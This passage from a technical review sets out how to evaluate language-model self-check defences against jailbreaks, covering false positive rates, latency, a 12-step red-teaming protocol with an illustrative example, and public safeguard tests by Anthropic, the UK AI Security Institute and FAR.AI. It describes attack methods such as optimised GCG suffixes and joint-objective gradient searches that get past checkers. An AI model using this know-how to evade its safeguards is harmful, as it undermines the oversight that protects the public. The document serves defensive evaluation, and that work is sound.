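Since refusing everything gives an ASR of zero, the evaluation also has to measure how many harmless requests the same system blocks.

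Brown and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless requests, first as written and then with two kinds of suffix. The untrained suffix was a row of exclamation marks, the string from which GCG starts its search. GCG had optimised the trained suffix against Vicuna. The table gives false positive rates for checkers that read the request.

| Checker | Plain request | Untrained suffix | Trained suffix |
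|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Azure | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Perspective | 1% | 19% | 100% |

The last column is doubtful for Azure and OpenAI. F1 scores elsewhere in the paper imply that the two services flagged only about 3% and 7% of harmful requests with a suffix trained on Vicuna. It would be very odd for them to flag harmless requests far more often, so the table may contain a mistake.

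Vicuna was clearly wrong to flag 91% of the requests with exclamation marks, since people often end messages that way. This result also strengthens the suspicion that Vicuna recognised attacked requests by their odd endings. Llama 3 flagged none of these requests, so it at least wasn't reacting to just any suffix.

It is less clear whether blocking a harmless request that contains a trained suffix is a mistake. Brown and colleagues call the right behaviour "unclear", because the suffix does no harm in that request but can produce harmful output when attached to another. Almost no ordinary user would type such a string by accident, so blocking it would affect very few innocent people. A company could reasonably choose to block known attack strings in any request.

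If a checker flags every trained suffix regardless of the request, its detection rate measures how well it detects suffixes and may not carry over to an attack written in ordinary prose. The checker might also block innocent text that looks strange, such as a pasted error log. Flags triggered by the suffix rather than the request belong in a separate row of the results. Counting them as ordinary false positives would make the checker look unusable, and counting them as correct detections would hide that it was reacting to the suffix.

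The low rates in the first column are encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers chose clearly safe requests, on subjects such as brewing coffee and changing motor oil. Even for these requests, a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

Checkers block more harmless requests when those requests look toxic. *SoK* found that SelfDefend's direct checker blocked 22.1% of a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. In SelfDefend's own test on ordinary instructions, the share answered fell by only about three percentage points with the same kind of checker. A harmless reply is good evidence that an alarming request was innocent, and *SoK* found fewer false positives when a checker could read the reply. WildGuard, a model trained to moderate chats, blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the request, but fewer than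 5% when it also read the reply.

### What a false positive rate means in use

Phute and colleagues measured a 9% false positive rate for Llama 2. At that rate, a service that receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, would block about 90,000 harmless ones. If its checker also caught 98% of the harmful requests, or 980, only about one in 93 blocked requests would be harmful.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful. A test on 100 harmless requests can't establish a rate that low. A tester would need about 3,700 harmless requests with no false positives to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 0.1%.

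The figure of 1,000 harmful requests per million is an assumption, and real services will differ. A tester can publish the two error rates and let each company apply its own share of harmful requests. The sample of harmless requests still has to resemble that company's traffic, because a service for chemistry students will get more harmless questions that sound alarming than a holiday-planning service will.

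### One fixed system for both tests

The attack test and the harmless-use test have to measure the same system. Suppose a checker with a strict threshold lets through 2% of attacks and blocks 20% of harmless requests, while a lenient threshold lets through 15% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests. A paper that reports 2% from the attack test and 1% from the harmless-use test combines results that neither threshold achieves together.

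The checking prompt can matter as much as the threshold, as it did when Phute and colleagues moved their question to the end of the prompt. The refusal rule also matters. If a checker gives unclear answers to 5% of inputs, an evaluator could count them as blocks in the attack test and as passes in the harmless test, making the defence look better in both.

The developer should therefore freeze the threshold, prompt, refusal rule, model versions and any limit on reply length before either test begins. The data used to choose these settings has to be separate from the data used in the final tests, to avoid overfitting.

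Freezing also gives the attacker a fixed target. If the developer loosens the threshold after the attack test because too many harmless requests failed, the reported ASR is probably too low for the new system. If the developer tightens it, the old false positive rate no longer applies, and attackers need a chance to adapt to the new setting. Nasr and colleagues note that some filters they tested showed slight resistance, but that it is unclear whether this would remain after tuning to an acceptable false positive rate.

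A single overall score can hide this trade-off. *SoK* ranked 13 guardrail set-ups by averaging five measures: delay, memory, false positives, ASR and the share of attacks that got past the guardrail. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, came first although it let through 60% of the attacks. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a request before deciding, had the lowest average ASR but came last when it read only the request, because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Someone who cares mainly about security would want the separate figures.

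### Delay and computing cost

Delay and memory use are part of the result because a developer can often lower the ASR by using a larger checker or calling it more often. *SoK* measures the extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and measures extra peak GPU memory the same way. Most of the guardrails it tested added no more than half a second to ordinary requests.

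Testers should report delay on harmless requests separately from delay on attacks. When a checker blocks an attack before the generator runs, the system skips the slowest step, so the average response can be faster with the defence than without it. *SoK* measured negative extra delays on attacks for this reason, but ordinary users don't get this saving.

Brown and colleagues report that generating 100 replies took about 20 minutes and checking them took two, or roughly 12 seconds and 1.2 seconds per reply. The check adds only a tenth to the generation time. But many chatbots show a reply as the model writes it, and a system that checks whole replies has to hold back the text until the check is done. A user who would have seen the first words almost immediately might then wait 13 seconds. A useful report therefore gives both the time to the first visible word and the total time, and includes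 the slowest few percent of requests as well as the average.

Memory and computing time also need separate figures. In *SoK*, Gradient Cuff used almost no extra memory but caused one of the longest delays. A self-check can also save memory by using the generator's own weights, but it still has to process another prompt for every request. Other people can estimate what the defence would require on their own hardware from the number of model calls and tokens read and written per request, provided the tester measured these at the same frozen settings as the two error rates.

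## A test protocol for self-check defences

In the evaluations described so far, some researchers attacked only the generator, some gave their search the wrong target, and some counted successes with an unreliable scorer. A tester can avoid most of these faults by working in a fixed order. The protocol below starts with the decisions that later results depend on, and leaves the attacks that need the most resources until a defence has survived those that need less.

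1. State the claim and the threat model. The claim determines which results would refute it. An optimised attack can refute "this defence withstands attackers who know how it works" but not "this defence stops jailbreaks already in circulation". Testers should write both down before the first test, because afterwards it is tempting to draw the threat model around the attacks that happened to fail.
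2. Freeze the pipeline, including the software that connects the models. Otherwise each result may describe a slightly different system.
3. Test the generator, the checker and the whole pipeline separately. A low ASR may come entirely from the generator's own refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests commercial models, needs similar access for its own work. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks companies for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off.
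4. Run static attacks as a first filter, since a defence that fails them needs no further testing. The attacks should come from people whose earlier attempts the developers didn't use to build the defence. Cunningham and colleagues followed this rule when they tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges.
5. Attack the pipeline with a joint objective, because separate attacks can't show whether one input gets past both models. Testers should try several weightings and confirm that the search beats the generator when the checker is off.
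6. Vary the attacker's knowledge and budget, one at a time. This shows how much protection would disappear if the checking prompt leaked, or if attackers were more patient than the developer expected.
7. Add human testers and tell them the design, because people still find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers at least to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.
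8. Take the worst result for each request, since an attacker needs only one method to work.
9. Use an independent scorer, which is less likely to repeat the checker's mistakes, and fix the scoring rules before the attacks begin.
10. Report how the same frozen system treats harmless requests, because a low ASR may come from refusing too much.
11. Release the code. When Athalye's team examined the 2018 image defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Few outsiders will do that for a defence that doesn't interest them.
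12. Retest after any change. Replaying the old attacks isn't enough, because the testers fitted them to the old version.

### A worked example

Suppose a team adds a self-check to an open chat model. The model answers yes or no to whether each of its own replies is harmful, and any reply it judges harmful is blocked. The team sends 200 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak from a public collection, and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. Two attacks succeed, so the team reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and calls the defence robust.

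The table applies the protocol to this defence. The defence is fictional and every figure is illustrative. All the attacks use the same 200 requests. From the second row on, human reviewers label the replies without knowing which system wrote them.

| Test | Illustrative result | Claim the row permits |
|---|---|---|
| Static prompts, pipeline, scored by refusal phrases | 2 of 200 (1%) | Few of these prompts get a reply without a refusal phrase |
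| Same replies, scored by people | 4 of 200 (2%) | The pipeline stops 98% of these prompts |
| Same prompts, generator alone | 30 of 200 (15%) | The generator stops 85% without help |
| New attack that ignores the checker, generator alone | 160 of 200 (80%) | The attack works |
| Same attack, pipeline | 12 of 200 (6%) | The checker stops most attacks of this kind by people who don't know about it |
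| Attack on the checker alone, using text the tester writes | 150 of 200 (75%) | The checker is easy to fool directly, but perhaps not through the generator |
| Joint objective with gradients, pipeline | 70 of 200 (35%) | The defence is not robust to an informed attacker who has the weights |
| Search without gradients, design unknown, 200 tries | 40 of 200 (20%) | Secrecy doesn't stop a patient attacker |
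| Same search, design known, 20 tries | 24 of 200 (12%) | A limit of 20 tries would help, if the service can enforce it |
| Same search, design known, 200 tries | 64 of 200 (32%) | Chat access is enough to beat the defence on about a third of requests |
| Ten people who know the design, 200 hours in total | 84 of 200 (42%) | Skilled people do better than this search |
| Worst result for each request, all attacks on the pipeline | 124 of 200 (62%) | An attacker with all these resources succeeds on at least 62% |
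| Harmless requests, same pipeline | 30 of 1,000 blocked (3%) | About 3% of similar harmless traffic will get a refusal |
| Reworded checking prompt, old attacks replayed | 20 of 200 (10%) | The new version stops most of the old attacks |
| Reworded checking prompt, newly adapted attacks | 116 of 200 (58%) | The new wording adds little against an informed attacker |

The 1% figure is a poor measure of the checker because the generator refused or failed to answer 170 of the 200 static prompts. The checker had only 30 harmful replies to catch and missed four, a miss rate of 13% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 31%). The team could have found out how few replies were harmful in an afternoon, by switching off the check and reading them.

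The 62% applies to an attacker who can compute gradients, run a long search and call on ten skilled people. The team should also report the worst result for each weaker attacker it cares about, using only the attacks available to that attacker. Someone with only a chat window can't run the gradient attack on the service itself, although in this case the model is open, so they could download it and run the attack on their own computer.

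The last two rows show why a retest needs new attacks. After the rewording, the ASR appears to fall from 62% to 10% when the testers replay the old attacks. Once they adapt their attacks, the difference is eight requests out of 200, which could easily be chance.

The team has to stop calling the check "robust", but it can still make the useful claim that the check stops most attacks by people who reuse old jailbreaks or don't know about the check, and that it blocks about 3% of harmless requests.

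### How developers and public institutes test deployed safeguards

The most detailed public tests come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of its weapons-related classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the successors. The classifiers are separately trained models, so these tests don't measure how well a model judges its own replies. In the first public test, Anthropic guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers trained from that same model, but the classifiers had also learned from many labelled examples.

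Sharma and colleagues also tried something much closer to a self-check, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify content without further training. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, including some designed to get past classifiers, a later version of the trained classifiers blocked more attacks than the prompted model. The trained classifiers also refused fewer ordinary requests and needed less computing. If anything, a self-check would probably do worse than the trained classifiers in the tests below.

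The UK institute's tests cover a company's safeguards as a whole. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report one such test of an OpenAI model. In all of these tests, a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most or all of a set of harmful requests.

| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
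|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | About 183 active participants in a paid programme, told the design | About 4,720 hours | One method answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None found |
| Anthropic, two-stage version | Participants in a paid programme | 569,000 queries | One method answers more than five of eight questions in that much detail | Five found, none covering all eight |
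| Anthropic, final version | Participants in a paid programme | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | Same | One found, after 30 hours, not covering all eight |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Experts at the UK institute | Six hours to develop the jailbreak | One method works on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied | Found |

Anthropic's tests follow much of the protocol. The company tested the whole system, paid people to try to break it, told the first group how it worked and defined success in advance. The tests also revealed a software error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply, which made one early report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

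In the first test, the version that withstood 4,720 hours of attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any company to accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused about 1.74% and did better on a sample of the recorded attacks. But testers never attacked that version directly, and Sharma and colleagues warn that its results may not be fully representative. Cunningham and colleagues did have human attackers test their final system, which also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

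The result also depends heavily on the claim being tested. No single report answered all ten questions in the first test, but at least four reports answered even the hardest question in half the detail of an unguarded model, so taking the worst result for each request would give an ASR of 100% at that level of detail. The developers wanted to stop any single method from getting answers across a whole subject, because a novice would need reliable answers to many questions. Their test measured that, but it would not support a claim that attackers got no harmful answers.

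(The 100% is probably too harsh. A language model graded the answers against lists of expected details, and testers learned to score well by asking harmless-sounding versions of the questions or getting very long replies. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.)

Comparisons between versions are weaker than they look in the table. The final version had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of any version. If its true rate had been the same as the two-stage version's, and vulnerabilities turned up at random, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest version's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the test between the earlier and later versions, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the largest reward to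 $35,000.

The test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard it can be to retest after a change. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute found the jailbreak, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because the system it received had a configuration problem. Knowing that OpenAI responded to the finding isn't enough to tell whether the response worked.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers more of the process around a test. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and then decide whether all this is enough. It recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or review it. It accepts results from existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside human and automated attacks. The 12 steps above are narrower and stricter because they concern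 what a developer may claim about one kind of defence.

### Objections to the standard

Small research groups can't afford the whole protocol. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first public test, and few universities could recruit 183 people to attack a prototype. But small groups can afford parts of it. Brown and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for their joint attacks, and trying to break a defence by hand takes only time.

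A group that can't complete the protocol can make a smaller claim. After the static tests, it can say that the defence stops a named set of old attacks. After a joint attack, it can say that the defence withstood a specific search with a given budget. It should make claims about informed attackers in general only after skilled outsiders have tried and failed to break the defence, and even then it should describe their effort. Researchers will keep making larger claims unless reviewers accept papers with these limited ones.

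Public challenges could spread the remaining burden. A group would submit a frozen pipeline that outsiders could query, and a shared team of attackers would test many defences. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to make their defences easy for people to query. The attackers would have to keep changing their methods, because defences tuned to last year's challenge would otherwise do well without resisting new attacks.

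Another objection is that tailored attacks make results impossible to compare. If one defence lets through 40% under one attack and another lets through 60% under a different one, the first may have scored better only because its attacker was less skilful. Nasr and colleagues accept that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. Testers can still use the same requests, scoring and budget for every defence while letting attackers choose their methods.

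*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates, made by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, differed more than a hundredfold. A gap that large is unlikely to come only from differences in how well the testers' methods suited each model, though a gap of 20% might. Cost estimates can't rank models that nobody managed to break. Two of the four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, and FAR.AI reports only that it found no universal jailbreak for them below about $14,000.

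Publishing a working jailbreak for a deployed model helps criminals until the developer fixes the weakness. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding attacks would be more dangerous, because developers would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. Both concerns are reasonable, and a report can largely address both. Readers need the attack's objective, access, budget and results to judge a defence, but they rarely need the prompts that worked. The testers can give those prompts to the developer and to a second team that confirms the result.

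Secrecy often goes further than that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Anthropic's paid programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without consent, even after they are fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings. Each company also grades the reports itself, using criteria that outsiders can't see. These rules keep dangerous prompts private, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own judgement of how serious a finding was.

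Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. They also want an independent organisation to receive and grade reports, as the CERT Coordination Center has received reports of software flaws since 1988. Both have an interest in these changes, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies and Gleave runs FAR.AI. But a third party would also help companies by making their own good results more believable.

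The last objection is that failing to break a defence proves nothing. This is logically correct. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is fully effective only if no attack can beat it, and no test can try every attack. For example, participants in the paid programme for Anthropic's two-stage version found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol survived FAR.AI's attacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

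A failed attack can be evidence that a defence works if there was good reason to expect the attack to succeed, such as its success against other defences. A developer could also test the human attackers by secretly weakening the checker in ten ways and counting how many of the weaknesses they find. Their failure to find anything else is fairly reassuring if they find nine of the ten, but means very little if they find two. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so this test would be more reliable for showing that a team is too weak than for showing that it is strong enough.

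### Is a breakable self-check worth deploying?

Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tested but still call such filters useful within limits, because they can block unsophisticated attacks. A self-check could be useful in the same way. Many people who try a jailbreak copy it from the internet and give up when it fails. In the worked example, the check would stop nearly all of them.

There is good evidence that safeguards can slow attacks without making them impossible. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's tests, Davies reports that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, which matches those times. These results are for complete sets of safeguards, so they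 don't show how much delay a self-check would add on its own.

Longer delays matter only if they make attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this effect. Human testers first record how many harmful requests they get the model to fulfil as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as opening a new account after a ban. Experts then estimate how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to cause harm after a given amount of work. The developer combines these results to estimate the risk with and without the safeguards.

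An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot, and 800 of them would give up within an hour. Without a self-check, a jailbreak takes ten minutes to find and all 1,000 succeed. With one, it takes five hours, and only the 200 most persistent succeed. But if one of them posts the jailbreak online, the other 800 can copy it. Let q be the share of the time during which a working jailbreak is public. The average number who succeed is then

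200 · (1 − q) + 1,000 · q

If a public jailbreak is available half the time, 600 people succeed. A developer who finds and blocks public jailbreaks quickly will therefore get much more protection from the same checker. The count also doesn't reflect how dangerous each attacker is, and the 200 who persist may include most of those who would do serious harm.

People who favour deploying a breakable self-check need more than its attack success rate. They need to measure how much longer an attack takes with the check than without it, using testers whose skills resemble those of real attackers. They also need to know how soon attackers give up, how long a published jailbreak keeps working, how many harmless requests the check blocks, and where deterred attackers go. If another model of similar ability takes a hundredth of the effort to break, a better checker may reduce misuse of one product without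 reducing misuse overall.

The argument against deploying a self-check is that it creates false confidence. A developer who sees a 1% attack success rate may release a more capable model, relax account limits or stop looking for misuse. Those decisions, rather than the checker itself, could make the product less safe than it was without the check.

Critics could test this claim too, by giving one group of product teams the 1% figure and another the full table, then comparing which other protections each group keeps. They could also look at whether companies that added a self-check weakened their other protections soon afterwards. If teams that see the full table keep their other protections, the remedy is better reporting, and the case against the self-check itself becomes much weaker.
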